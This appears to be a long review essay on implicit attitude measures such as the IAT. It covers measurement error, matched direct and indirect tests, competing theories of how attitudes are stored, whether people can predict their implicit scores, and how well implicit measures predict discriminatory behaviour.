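The correction for attenuation removes only random error, not method variance, which is likely to affect a person in the same way each time they take the same kind of test. *Neuroticism explains unwanted variance in Implicit Association Tests of personality* describes how this happens on the IAT. One of the two pairings is harder, and people who are bad at switching between tasks slow down more on it, which makes their scores more extreme for a reason unrelated to their attitudes. Because this happens throughout the test, it makes the IAT look more reliable.

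Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that implicit and explicit measures mostly reflect the same attitude, and that they correlate weakly because of random and systematic measurement error. Suppose that everyone has a single attitude, and that the variation in scores on the two measures breaks down as follows:

| Source of variation | IAT | Questionnaire |
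| --- | --- | --- |
| The attitude | 20% | 45% |
| Method | 30% | 35% |
| Random error | 50% | 20% |

As in the example above, the correlation between the measures is √(.20 × .45), or .30, and their reliabilities are .50 and .80. A researcher who corrected for random error would get .47 and might conclude that people have two loosely related attitudes, even though in this case they have only one. The percentages are invented, except for the 20%, which is the share of valid variance that Schimmack assumes for the race IAT.

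To test the argument, researchers need several measures of each kind. If people have a separate implicit attitude, two indirect measures should correlate better with each other than with self-ratings. Schimmack uses data from Vianello and Bar-Anan, two psychologists who defend the IAT:

| Topic | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and evaluative priming | IAT and evaluative priming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
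| Race | .31 | .15 | .24 |
| Politics | .63 | .39 | .38 |
| Self-esteem | .13 | −.05 | .02 |

On all three topics, the IAT correlated better with self-ratings than with evaluative priming, the other indirect measure. This is weaker evidence against a separate implicit attitude than it seems, because evaluative priming is too unreliable to correlate strongly with anything. The race figures also pose a difficulty for Schimmack. A single attitude can produce them without any method variance, but only if it accounts for about 50% of the variation in IAT scores and 19% of the variation in self-ratings. Otherwise, the two timed tasks must share something that self-ratings lack, which could be method variance or an implicit attitude.

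Psychologists try to settle such questions by estimating *latent variables* from what several measures have in common. One might represent what the indirect measures share, and another what the self-ratings share. For politics, the two correlate at about .9, so implicit attitudes seem to differ little from explicit ones. Replication Index, Schimmack's blog, reports a correlation of .66 for race, using a model that assumes almost no method variance (differences in scores caused by how people cope with the task) in the IAT and its variants. If that assumption is wrong, the "implicit attitude" variable partly measures those differences, and the true correlation could be higher.

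The IAT researchers Vianello and Bar-Anan replied to an earlier version of this critique. Schimmack says they rejected his statistical models and proposed one in which implicit attitudes add something to explicit ones. He answers that his model is simpler and fits the data better. He adds that in their model, the politics IAT is negatively related to the factor that represents the IAT method, which is hard to make sense of. This is a fair objection to their model, but it doesn't show that his is right, because quite different models can fit the same correlations.

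Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham argued instead that a strong overlap between the measures is compatible with how many researchers already think about implicit evaluation, that there is plenty of other evidence of dissociations, and that attitudes arise from a person and a situation together. Schimmack responded to the last point with a study that measured the racial attitudes of more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. IAT scores correlated with warmth ratings at about .20 on the same occasion and about .18 on different occasions. If the situation shifted a single attitude underlying both measures, they should have moved together, making the same-occasion correlations clearly higher.

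The medical students' data also show that noise and passing moods don't fully explain the gap. Between the first and last occasions, the IAT correlated with itself at .40 and the warmth ratings with themselves at .43, while each correlated with the other at .18. Dividing .18 by √(.40 × .43) gives a correlation of about .43 between the stable parts of the two measures. So the race IAT measures something that lasts for years and that warmth ratings mostly miss. Schimmack attributes this to method variance, but a lasting implicit attitude would produce the same numbers.

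### Making the tests alike

Giving people implicit and explicit tests that are otherwise the same shows more directly how much method matters. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, did this with the affect misattribution procedure. In the indirect version, which is the usual task, students rated a Chinese character while trying to ignore the Black or White face shown before it. In the direct version, they rated the face and tried to ignore the character. Both versions used the same pictures, timing and four-point scale, so they differed only in which picture the students intended to rate.

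In the first study, with 75 students, the direct and indirect versions correlated at .64. Each correlated at only about .25 with two standard questionnaires on racial attitudes, which included statements about matters such as integration. The direct ratings of faces were as explicit as the questionnaires, so the indirect ratings' low correlation with the questionnaires may not be due to their being implicit. Similarly, Gawronski found that ratings of racial categories barely correlate with ratings of individual faces.

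Differences in reliability don't explain the result. Correcting for the reliabilities of the indirect and direct versions (.69 and .71) raises their correlation from .64 to .91. The corrected correlation between the indirect version and the more closely related questionnaire is only .34.

The second study, with 48 students, varied by degrees how similar the implicit and explicit tests were. It used group names such as "African Americans" as well as faces, and added an ordinary feeling thermometer. Scores on the implicit test with group names correlated at .65 with direct ratings of the names, .48 with the thermometer, and .38 and .46 with the two questionnaires. Across all ten pairs of an implicit and an explicit test, the pairs' similarity ranking correlated at .90 with the size of the correlation between their scores. With so few students, most of the individual differences could be chance,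 but the overall trend is harder to attribute to chance.

Similar tests could also agree because some people use a scale in the same peculiar way whatever they are rating. To check this, Payne and colleagues gave 63 students implicit and explicit versions of a test about race and a test comparing beer with water. The two versions correlated at .44 for race and .41 for drinks, but ratings of race and drinks were not significantly correlated, even when students used the same version for both. This rules out a general habit of responding, but students may still have liked or disliked particular faces for reasons unrelated to race, which would raise the agreement between two tests that use the same photographs.

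### Social pressure and the replications

The fourth study tested whether results on matched direct and indirect tests can still differ. Half of the 71 students read instructions to answer honestly even if their opinions were not "politically correct", and the other half read instructions to watch for racial bias in themselves. The direct and indirect versions correlated at .71 in the first half and .31 in the second. Students told to watch for bias moved their direct ratings towards treating the racial groups equally, whichever group they favoured on the indirect version.

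Later attempts to repeat this study had mixed results. An Italian replication found correlations of .63 under low pressure and .40 under high pressure, a much smaller effect than the original and only just significant (p = .045). *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Andrighetto et al., 2020) then tested 1,103 students at four American and four Italian universities and found no overall effect. Pressure made no reliable difference in Italy, and the effect was reversed in the United States, with correlations of .47 under low pressure and .58 under high pressure. FORRT's replication atlas lists one success and one failure.

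Ebersole and colleagues speculate that American students in 2016 and 2017 may have reacted against the instructions, some resenting a warning about prejudice and others resenting permission to be politically incorrect. The original result may also have been a fluke, since it came from fewer than 40 students in each group. Either way, there is little evidence that social pressure is a major reason for the gap, especially since self-presentation had only a small effect in Nosek's study.

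The failure doesn't count against the claim that similar tests agree better, because the matched tests still correlated strongly. But the replications don't fully confirm the claim, because they included no unmatched questionnaire and so couldn't show that matching had raised the correlation.

### How much of the gap is left

For a topic like race, correcting an observed correlation of .30 for random error raises the variation that the two measures share from 9% to about 22%. The American students in Many Labs 5 give the best idea of how much matching the tests adds. If their tests had reliabilities of about .75, similar to those in the original studies, the same correction would raise the correlations from .47 and .58 to .63 and .77, which means 40% to 60% of the variation is shared. The comparison is rough because the .30 comes from the IAT and the Many Labs 5 correlations come from a different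 task, but it suggests that differences between the tests matter at least as much as random error. Around half of the variation is still unexplained. For politics, the latent variables correlate at about .9, which leaves less than a fifth unexplained.

Some of the disagreement that matching removes comes from asking about different things, not from a fault in the tests. Someone can sincerely feel one way about integration on a questionnaire and another way about a stranger's face. The man who is trying to eat less meat might say he prefers stew because he is thinking about his diet, and quickly sort burgers with pleasant words because he is looking at a picture of one. A researcher would have to ask him about the lunch in the picture to show that he has two evaluations of the same lunch.

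Neither correction accounts for the nine pairs for which the average preferences pointed in opposite directions. Random error can't produce them, and researchers can't easily check them with matched tests of this kind. Payne and colleagues warn against comparing average scores on their two versions, because people rate a meaningless character closer to neutral than a face. A theory of two attitudes would have to explain these opposed averages, and the remaining half of the variation on race, better than a theory of one.

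## Whether the mind holds one attitude or two

How people store or produce evaluations might explain the conflicts that random error can't. Psychologists have proposed four main theories, which differ on whether memory holds one overall evaluation of a thing, two, or none.

Suppose a woman has enjoyed smoking for twenty years and has recently read enough about lung cancer to change her mind. She hasn't managed to quit, but she condemns smoking whenever anyone asks. On an indirect measure, she still responds faster when pictures of cigarettes share a key with pleasant words. All four theories can explain this gap, but they make different predictions about what would widen or close it.

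### Four theories

The simplest account is Russell Fazio's MODE model, short for "Motivation and Opportunity as DEterminants", which he proposed in 1990. It treats an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and an overall evaluation of it. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) explains that these links vary in strength. Someone who ignores college basketball may have no stored evaluation of any team, whereas a fan feels a flash of dislike on seeing a rival's name. *The MODE model*, by Fazio and Olson, describes evaluative priming experiments in which a word such as "anchovies" had a larger effect if the person could evaluate the thing quickly when asked.

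On this theory, the smoker's memory links smoking to "good", and the indirect measure picks up the link. A questionnaire gives her time to think about tumours before she answers, so she reports a negative attitude although the stored one hasn't changed. This takes effort, so she needs both a motive and an opportunity. Sanbonmatsu and Fazio tested these two conditions in 1990 by describing two department stores to people and asking where they would shop for a camera. One store was better overall, but the other had the better camera department. People who had plenty of time and expected to explain their choice in public were more likely to pick the store with the better cameras. Those who lacked either the time or the motive relied more on their overall impression.

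The MODE model therefore predicts that the smoker will speak more favorably of smoking when she has to answer quickly. It also allows the stored evaluation to change. Repeating an evaluation strengthens it, so if she condemns smoking often enough, "bad" may become the first thing that comes to mind.

Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed in 2000 that people who change their minds often keep the earlier attitude. In their theory of *dual attitudes*, the smoker keeps her favourable evaluation of smoking and adds an unfavourable one. The new evaluation overrides the old one when she has the mental capacity to retrieve it. Under this theory, as under Fazio's, she would speak more favourably of smoking when rushed, so time pressure can't distinguish the two theories.

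*The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes* (Petty, Briñol and DeMarree, 2007) describes three further assumptions that many supporters of dual attitudes make. The two attitudes are stored in separate memory systems, they come from different kinds of learning (repeated pairings for the implicit attitude, reasoning for the explicit one), and they guide behaviour in different situations. If so, researchers should be able to change either attitude without changing the other. The smoker also shouldn't feel torn, because her two attitudes would never be active at the same time.

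Gawronski and Bodenhausen's *associative-propositional evaluation model*, from 2006, assumes that people don't store overall evaluations. The smoker associates pleasant feelings with cigarettes and also has beliefs about them. When someone asks, she turns the feeling into a statement, "I like smoking", and checks it against whatever else she has in mind, such as "smoking kills people" and "I don't like things that kill people". These clash, so she rejects the first statement, but the feeling remains and shows up on the indirect measure. If she instead persuaded herself that the risks are exaggerated, the clash would disappear and she would report liking cigarettes, with no change in her implicit attitude. Petty and colleagues doubt that people store no overall evaluations. They ask why a mind would link laziness to "bad" but never link lazy Fred to "bad".

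In their own *meta-cognitive model*, memory can link one thing to both "good" and "bad", and the person can tag either link as true or false. When the smoker first accepted the evidence about cancer, she endorsed both links and was openly ambivalent. Later she tagged the "good" link as false, but the link remained in memory. Suppose the links have strengths of 0.6 for "good" and 0.4 for "bad". The tags have little effect on an indirect measure, so it comes out at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of smoking. A questionnaire gives her time to retrieve the tag, and if she then discounts the "good" link completely, she reports −0.4.

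| Theory | What the smoker's memory holds | Why the measures disagree | A prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MODE | One evaluation, "good" | She thinks of the harms before answering a questionnaire | Repeated condemnation eventually changes the stored evaluation |
| Dual attitudes | An old "good" and a new "bad", stored separately | Each kind of measure retrieves a different attitude | Different kinds of learning change the two attitudes separately |
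| Associative-propositional | Feelings and beliefs, with no overall evaluation | She rejects "I like smoking" because it clashes with her beliefs | Doubts about the risks change her report and leave the feeling alone |
| Meta-cognitive | Links to both "good" and "bad", with "good" tagged as false | Indirect measures mostly miss the tag | The rejected evaluation can return if she forgets the tag |

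The meta-cognitive model also covers cases in which the implicit attitude is the newer one. Petty and colleagues imagine a contented smoker who sees a campaign with photographs of black lungs and begins to feel uneasy whenever he opens a packet. A friend points out that the campaign is manipulative, and he rejects its message. He still reports liking cigarettes, but an indirect measure would detect the new unease. If he later forgets why he rejected the campaign, his reported attitude should become more negative too. This would be a *sleeper effect*, in which a message that people first dismiss persuades them later. The model predicts that the effect will be largest in people who had the largest gap between the two measures just after the message. Nobody had tested this prediction by 2007.

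### Evidence that fits more than one theory

The theories are hard to tell apart because most of them can explain the same gap between indirect and direct measures after the fact. In an experiment by DeCoster and colleagues, people saw photographs with captions such as "Sam is smart" and "Jack is not smart". Jack came out as smart on an indirect measure and as not smart on a direct one. DeCoster and colleagues concluded that people store opposite impressions of Jack in two memory systems, one of which can't handle the word "not". Petty and colleagues reply that people could store a single link between Jack and "smart" with a tag marking it as false, which would produce the same scores.

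An experiment by Petty and others resembles the smoker's change of mind more closely. It first conditioned students to like or dislike a stranger by pairing the stranger with pleasant or unpleasant things. The students then read the stranger's opinions on several important issues, which either matched or opposed their own. When these opinions contradicted the first impression, the students' reported attitudes changed more than their scores on evaluative priming did. We would expect this if the first impression survived, but the result doesn't show whether it survived as a separate attitude, a rejected link or a feeling.

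A better test is whether a gap between someone's implicit and explicit attitudes bothers them. If the two attitudes don't interact, it shouldn't. In the meta-cognitive model, the gap should make them uneasy even though they would deny being ambivalent. People who are openly ambivalent about an issue are known to think harder about it, so under this model people with a gap should too. Briñol, Petty and Wheeler measured students' self-esteem with an IAT and a questionnaire, then gave them strong or weak arguments for eating vegetables. When the message was presented as relevant to the students themselves, those with a larger gap between the two measures distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments, a sign that they were reading carefully. When the message was about the properties of vegetables, the gap made no difference. In another study, students with larger gaps were quicker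 to associate themselves with words about doubt on an IAT, but didn't report more doubt.

These results are evidence, though not strong evidence, against the view that the two attitudes are independent. Indirect measures of self-esteem barely correlate with each other, so a gap between IAT and questionnaire scores may have little to do with self-esteem. The gap was also an absolute difference, so people with unusually high or low questionnaire scores would tend to have large gaps whatever their IAT scores. These people may read messages about themselves more carefully for some other reason.

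### Flashed words and described behaviour

*Of Two Minds* (Rydell, McConnell and colleagues, 2006) provides the most striking evidence for separate learning. As participants read descriptions of what a stranger had done, pleasant or unpleasant words flashed up too briefly for them to notice. In the critical condition, good deeds were paired with unpleasant words, or bad deeds with pleasant ones.

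Ratings of the stranger followed the descriptions, while IAT scores followed the flashed words. People who read about a kind man while unpleasant words flashed by liked him on a questionnaire and disliked him on an IAT. When the researchers changed the information, each attitude changed in line with its own source. The other theories are compatible with this result, but the dual-attitudes theory predicted it most directly. The result also seemed to show that people can acquire an attitude without noticing what caused it.

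Heycke, Haaf and Stahl (2018) ran two preregistered replications of the experiment, and the implicit measure did not follow the flashed words in either. The first used some different words from the original, because the team learned of the mismatch only after collecting the data. The second also corrected a flaw in the original, where some of the flashed words had appeared in the descriptions too. The samples were small, with 51 complete data sets in one study, so a defender of the original finding could still have attributed the results to chance or a detail of the procedure.

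Two further attempts make that defence very hard to sustain. In *Of Two Minds: A registered replication*, Aust, Heycke and colleagues (in press) tested 593 people in four countries and three languages, and showed the words for 13 to 27 milliseconds. The range matters because a word can be shown too briefly to have any effect or long enough for people to read it. They again found overwhelming evidence against the dissociation and call the original effect "replicably non-replicable". Heycke worked on all four attempts, so they aren't fully independent, but registered plans leave researchers little room to influence a result.

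There is still some evidence that implicit attitudes respond more to some experiences than to others. *Hooked on a feeling* (2015) reports that emotional anti-smoking messages changed implicit evaluations of smoking more than factual messages did. If a smoker's implicit attitude depends on how cigarettes make her feel, a disgusting photograph should affect it more than a mortality table. But the finding doesn't require a separate memory system, and it is consistent with all four theories.

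Reasoning also affects implicit attitudes. Kurdi and Dunham (2021), in *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*, gave people statements of the form "if A, then B", followed by information about whether one part was true. People who learned that A was true could validly infer B. Others learned that B was true, and some of them inferred A, which doesn't follow. Implicit attitudes, measured with the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure, matched what people had inferred, even when the inference was mistaken. A memory system that only counted how often things appear together couldn't produce this result, which is a problem for the view that implicit attitudes come only from repeated pairings.

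### Predicting one's own scores

Many supporters of dual attitudes assume that implicit attitudes are unconscious. If so, the smoker shouldn't be able to predict her IAT result. In the associative-propositional model, she may be well aware of her pleasant reaction to cigarettes but refuse to endorse it. A weak correlation between her reported and implicit attitudes is consistent with both views, because people can be aware of a feeling and still leave it out of their answer. To find out whether people are aware of the reaction, researchers have to ask about it directly.

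In 2014, Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on IATs about five pairs of social groups, then correlated each person's predictions with their scores. Suppose someone predicts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where positive numbers mean a preference for the first group in the pair, and then scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation is .84, so this person has a good idea of which of their preferences are stronger, but two of the five predictions point in the wrong direction. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that people can tell when their implicit attitude is the opposite of their explicit one.

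Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 exact replications from Canada, the United States and Germany. In all 17, people predicted the patterns of their implicit attitudes, with an average corrected within-person correlation of .56. The correction is probably for the shape of the distribution, not for measurement error. With five pairs per person, many people have very high correlations and a few have very low ones, which lowers a simple average. *Awareness and Calibration* (2024) makes such an adjustment in a study of baked goods, where the average correlation among 104 people was .41 before it and .55 after it. People can therefore predict their implicit attitudes to food about as well as those to social groups.

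Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 replications. Morris and Kurdi (2023) ran large independent studies for *Awareness of implicit attitudes*, and found a considerably smaller effect in one that closely followed the original procedure. They point out that they tested a relatively diverse group of adults online, which may explain the difference. The meta-analysis supports this explanation, since the corrected correlation was .61 in the laboratory and .37 online. The general public also did worse than students.

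*Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) found that people could also predict their scores on two other indirect measures. *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* (Gawronski and Corneille, 2024) found surprisingly little strong evidence for unawareness. *Trait-Unconsciousness, State-Unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluation* (Hahn and Goedderz, 2020) suggests a compromise, in which people can notice these reactions when they attend to them but sometimes have them without noticing. The smoker might enjoy the smell of a colleague's cigarette without noticing the pleasure, yet describe it accurately if asked.

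### Introspection or inference

A correct prediction doesn't show how the person arrived at it. The smoker might look at a cigarette, feel a small pull towards it and predict a favourable score, which would be introspection. Or she might infer, as a stranger who knew her history could, that anyone who has smoked for twenty years must have some liking for cigarettes.

The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people know their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that people in Hahn's experiment made their predictions before the test, so they couldn't have observed their behaviour on it. This objection is hasty, since people can extrapolate from past behaviour, from what they know about their society or from the attitudes they would report.

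Supporters of introspection have tried to rule out the second of these sources, knowledge about society. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) had people predict their scores on five IATs about gender stereotypes. People's predictions fitted their own scores better than a random other person's predictions or the typical pattern did, so they used more than knowledge about society. But people also know their own explicit attitudes, and that alone could explain the advantage.

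The 17 replications provide evidence against this. When Goedderz and colleagues took people's predictions into account, the relation between reported attitudes and IAT scores changed from positive to negative. If people had only copied their reported attitudes into their predictions, the predictions should have added no information about IAT scores. People must have used something else as well, though it could have been a mixture of cues rather than a feeling. The negative relation also suggests that some people relied too heavily on their reported attitudes. This was more common online and explains much of why online predictions were worse.

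### Making the two attitudes disagree

To remove these cues, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026) designed eight experiments with 6,794 people, reported in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*. They used targets that were new to participants, so nobody could rely on knowing which groups society looks down on. They also pushed participants' implicit and explicit attitudes toward each target in opposite directions. Participants who detected their implicit attitude by introspection would predict it correctly, but those who guessed from their explicit attitude would get the direction wrong.

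Participants learned about the targets through impression formation, in which people learn about someone they have never met, or attribute conditioning, in which a target takes on a quality of the things that appear with it. Some experiments compared different people, and others compared the same person's responses to different targets. The indirect measure was either an Implicit Association Test (IAT) or evaluative priming.

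On average, people predicted that their implicit attitudes had moved in the same direction as their explicit ones, but their implicit attitudes had moved in the opposite direction. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the shifts in standardised units. Explicit attitudes moved by 0.59, and implicit attitudes moved by 0.22 in the opposite direction. Predictions moved by 0.37 in the same direction as explicit attitudes.

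The same version also relates each person's prediction to their own implicit score. The overall relation was 0.30, but it came almost entirely from people whose two attitudes pointed the same way (0.35, compared with 0.06 for people whose attitudes conflicted). If these are correlations, predictions accounted for about 12% of the variation in implicit scores in the first group and less than 0.5% in the second. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, an even earlier draft, has slightly different estimates (0.38 and 0.11) but the same pattern.

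This is hard to explain if people learn their implicit attitudes by introspection. The smoker who disapproves of cigarettes should still be able to feel a pull towards them. If anything, a reaction that clashes with her opinion should be easier to notice. The pattern makes sense if people mostly guess their implicit attitude from their explicit one, because that gives the right answer only when the two agree.

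The comparison between individuals still calls for some caution because single scores are noisy. People whose attitudes seem to conflict therefore include an unusually large share with misleading scores, which nobody could predict. The average shifts don't have this problem.

The average shifts have a different weakness. Explicit attitudes moved almost three times as far as implicit ones, so people could have sensed both and reported a blend. If the standardised shifts are treated as being on the same scale, a blend of 73% explicit and 27% implicit would give 0.73 × 0.59 − 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.37, which is the shift in the predictions. The experiments rule out accurate introspection for these targets, but not a faint sense of the implicit attitude that the explicit one outweighs.

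*The Explicit Anchor* (Nudler, Morris and Kurdi, 2026) provides further evidence for inference. Its three experiments, with 3,182 people, used made-up words and varied whether implicit and explicit attitudes to a word agreed. They did this through *relational conditioning*, in which people learn both that two things go together and how they are related. If a made-up drug always appears next to pictures of illness but people learn that it prevents the illness, the pairing should make the drug seem bad, while the relation should make it seem good. Predictions were accurate when the two attitudes agreed and worse than chance when they didn't. Because the researchers created the conflicts themselves, they didn't have to rely on noisy scores to identify people who had them.

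Nudler and colleagues propose that people anchor on their explicit attitude and then adjust for whatever else they know, such as the prejudices common in their culture. This would also account for much, though perhaps not all, of the success with familiar social groups, where people have plenty of such knowledge. A reaction acquired in the last ten minutes could be too weak to feel, whereas the smoker has had twenty years to become familiar with hers. Kurdi and colleagues concluded in their first draft that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious, but in the published paper they treat this as one interpretation among several, which seems right. An experiment that created strong, long-practised implicit attitudes and then reversed the explicit ones would test introspection more fairly, but it would be slow and expensive.

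### What the experiments leave of each theory

The eight experiments show that researchers can deliberately make implicit and explicit attitudes diverge, whatever the results imply about awareness. The Rydell procedure fails to do this, but other kinds of learning succeed. This matters for the dispute over measurement because neither random error nor a person's general skill at sorting tasks can make two measures of the same new target move in opposite directions. The results also held for both the IAT and evaluative priming, so a quirk of one task is an unlikely cause. A critic could still argue that both tasks measure which things have appeared together, whether or not the person evaluates them accordingly.

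The boldest claim of the theory of dual attitudes is that implicit attitudes come from a separate kind of learning, which works without awareness and ignores reasoning. The evidence for this was always narrow, and the best experiment supporting it doesn't replicate. The more modest claim, that an old evaluation can survive a change of mind, is better supported, and the prediction experiments make it more plausible that people sometimes can't detect the old evaluation. But implicit and explicit measures could shift in opposite directions even if the mind stored only one attitude.

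The MODE model can explain conflicting implicit and explicit responses with one attitude. Perhaps the drug acquires a stored link to "bad" because it appears next to illness, and people correct for this when they have time to answer. But the model doesn't make clear why the correction doesn't become the stored evaluation. Fazio and Olson insist that people can form stored attitudes by reasoning as well as by conditioning, so someone who has just worked out that the drug is good should be able to store that evaluation. Fazio could answer that a conclusion reached once makes only a weak link. If so, people who repeat the conclusion many times should come to evaluate the drug positively on the indirect measure too.

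Opposite shifts are easiest to explain with the associative-propositional model, in which pairings change the feeling and information about how things are related changes what people accept as true. The failed predictions are harder to explain, because in this model people turn the feeling into a statement before rejecting it, so they should be aware of the feeling. Kurdi and Dunham's finding that implicit attitudes follow people's inferences, including bad ones, also means that reasoning must be able to create new associations. The model can allow for that, but the more freely reasoning and association influence each other, the fewer results would count against it.

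This problem is worse for the meta-cognitive model. Either link can come from any kind of learning, and the person can reject either one, so almost any pair of scores fits the model. Petty and colleagues also acknowledge that no definitive research shows that people store the tags, rather than concluding anew each time that they disagree with their first reaction.

The model does, however, distinguish between endorsing both "good" and "bad" and rejecting "good". If the smoker endorses both, she has two objectives in the ordinary sense, because she ranks smoking higher for its pleasure and lower for its harm. If she has rejected "good", her implicit attitude may be left over from an objective she no longer has. Her score on an indirect measure could be the same in both cases.

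## Whether implicit attitudes influence behaviour

An evaluation that never affects what a person does probably shouldn't count as a separate objective. If the smoker's old liking for cigarettes doesn't affect how much she smokes, it adds little to an account of her preferences. An objective might be outweighed whenever it conflicts with a stronger one, but it should still influence her when the stronger one isn't at stake.

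Researchers have made three different claims about implicit attitudes and behaviour, which for smoking would be:

- *Prediction*: smokers with more favourable implicit attitudes to cigarettes smoke more.
- *Prediction beyond self-report*: among smokers who say the same things about cigarettes, those with more favourable implicit attitudes smoke more.
- *Causation*: making a smoker's implicit attitude less favourable would make her smoke less.

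Implicit measures can help predict behaviour beyond self-report even if people don't have separate implicit and explicit attitudes. In *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, Feraco (2025) simulated 1,000 people who each had a single attitude that influenced their behaviour. An "explicit" and an "implicit" measure both recorded this attitude with some noise, and the implicit one was noisier. When Feraco used both to predict behaviour, each contributed significantly (.19 and .10). Each measure contains some information that the other lacks, just as two inaccurate bathroom scales give a better idea of someone's weight than one.

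### What the meta-analyses found

Three large meta-analyses of the IAT seem to disagree about how well it predicts behaviour.

| Meta-analysis | Topics | IAT | Self-report | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenwald, Poehlman and others, 2009 | All | .274 | .361 | Correlation |
| The same, race only | Behaviour between Black and White people | .236 | .118 | Correlation |
| Oswald, Mitchell and others, 2013 | Race | About .15 | About the same | Correlation |
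| Kurdi, Seau and others, 2019 | Social groups | .14 | .11 | Unique contribution |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .274 means that someone above average on the IAT has a 59% chance of being above average on the behaviour, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. For self-report, with a correlation of .361, the chance is 62%.

A 2009 meta-analysis found that the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicted behaviour better than self-report did when the topic was race, perhaps because people are less frank about race than about most topics. It also found that both measures predicted behaviour better on topics where they agreed with each other. So the IAT tended to do best on topics where there was least need to assume a separate implicit attitude.

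Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek later attributed much of the gap between the 2009 and 2013 results to the outcomes each team had counted. The 2009 team included only outcomes that they had a theoretical reason to expect the IAT to predict, while Oswald's team also included others. Neither policy is clearly right. Researchers who already know the results may too easily decide that there was no reason to expect the IAT to predict the outcomes it missed, but an average that includes unrelated outcomes is a poor measure of how well the IAT predicts related ones.

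The 2019 figures look lower partly because they are unique contributions. If two people give the same self-report but differ by one standard deviation on the IAT, a contribution of .14 means that we should expect their behaviour to differ by .14 standard deviations. We can put the 2009 figures for all topics on a similar footing. If r(I,B) is the correlation between the implicit measure and behaviour, and E stands for the explicit measure, then:

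unique contribution of I = (r(I,B) − r(E,B) × r(I,E)) / (1 − r(I,E)²)

Assuming the .24 correlation that Hofmann's meta-analysis found between implicit and explicit measures, the IAT's contribution is about .20 and self-report's is about .31. On this rough comparison, the contributions fell to .14 and .11 in the 2019 meta-analysis. Self-report probably fell further because that meta-analysis left out politics and consumer goods, where people have little reason to hide what they like.

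Results also varied widely between studies. Kurdi's team found an average correlation of .37 in the few studies that combined several good features, such as a standard IAT and a close match between the attitude and the behaviour, and .02 in the few that lacked them. A close match may well matter, because in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, White Americans' implicit attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted their support for a Black plaintiff in a relevant legal case, even after controlling for their self-reported attitudes. The advantage of the standard IAT is less certain. When Axt and colleagues compared four indirect measures in 2023, across more than 100,000 people and 250 outcomes, the single-category IAT predicted best, both on its own and after controlling for self-report.

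### The adversarial collaboration

Many of the studies in these meta-analyses were small, and the researchers who combined them disagreed about the IAT from the start. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The collaborators included Mitchell and Tetlock, who worked on the critical 2013 meta-analysis, and Vianello, who had defended the IAT against Schimmack.

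They studied 2,114 White Americans with four indirect measures: the race IAT, a single-category IAT about Black people, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure. They also used four self-report measures and four laboratory measures of discrimination, which included:

- *A trust game*. One player decides how much money to pass to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and can return some. A biased player trusts White partners with more.
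- *An ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A biased player rejects offers from Black proposers that they would accept from White ones.
- *The Judgment Bias Task*. People judge a series of candidates with better or worse qualifications, and a biased judge sets a lower bar for one group.

Earlier experiments with both games linked higher race IAT scores to worse treatment of Black partners. *The Judgment Bias Task* explains that a series of decisions is useful because one decision per person can't show who is more biased than whom. In an older experiment, for example, people chose once between two fictional college applicants, one Black and one White, and favoured the Black applicant whichever strengths each had. This showed only that the group as a whole was biased.

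The collaborators combined each set of four measures into a latent variable, which removes much of the random error, and then repeated the analysis in many reasonable ways. Self-report explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and implicit attitudes explained about an additional 2.5%.

These percentages refer to a general tendency to discriminate, estimated from all four behavioural measures. Single decisions are much harder to predict. Explaining 45% of the variation in the general tendency corresponds to a correlation of about .67. If behaviour in a single game correlated at .40 with that tendency, even an error-free measure of explicit attitudes would correlate with it at only .27, explaining 7% of the variation in that game. Raw scores on indirect measures predicted behaviour even less well. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) lists the race IAT's correlations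 with the four behavioural measures as .03, .14, .05 and .11.

Self-report's large advantage contradicts the 2009 result for race. One likely reason is that four scales together measure an explicit attitude more fully than the single scale used in many older studies. People may also have become more open about prejudice, as Schimmack argues in *Open Science Requires Open Admission of Mistakes* (2026), a later post on Replication Index.

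The study reports partial support for the idea that indirect measures predict behaviour better for people with weaker *executive function* (the ability to control attention and impulses) and for people less motivated to control their prejudice. Fazio's MODE model predicts this pattern, because these people are less able or less motivated to override a stored evaluation. The pattern is also the study's best evidence that implicit attitudes matter more for some people than the 2.5% suggests.

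The researchers disagreed about what the small overall effect means, and said the results allow both optimistic and pessimistic readings. They all want the next studies to test organisations where people have to answer for their decisions.

### What the two IATs share

Schimmack objects that the 2.5% depends on a questionable assumption about method variance. In the published model, implicit and explicit attitudes correlate at .41, which makes them look fairly distinct. In Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, he reanalysed the data with a different model and got a correlation of about .74.

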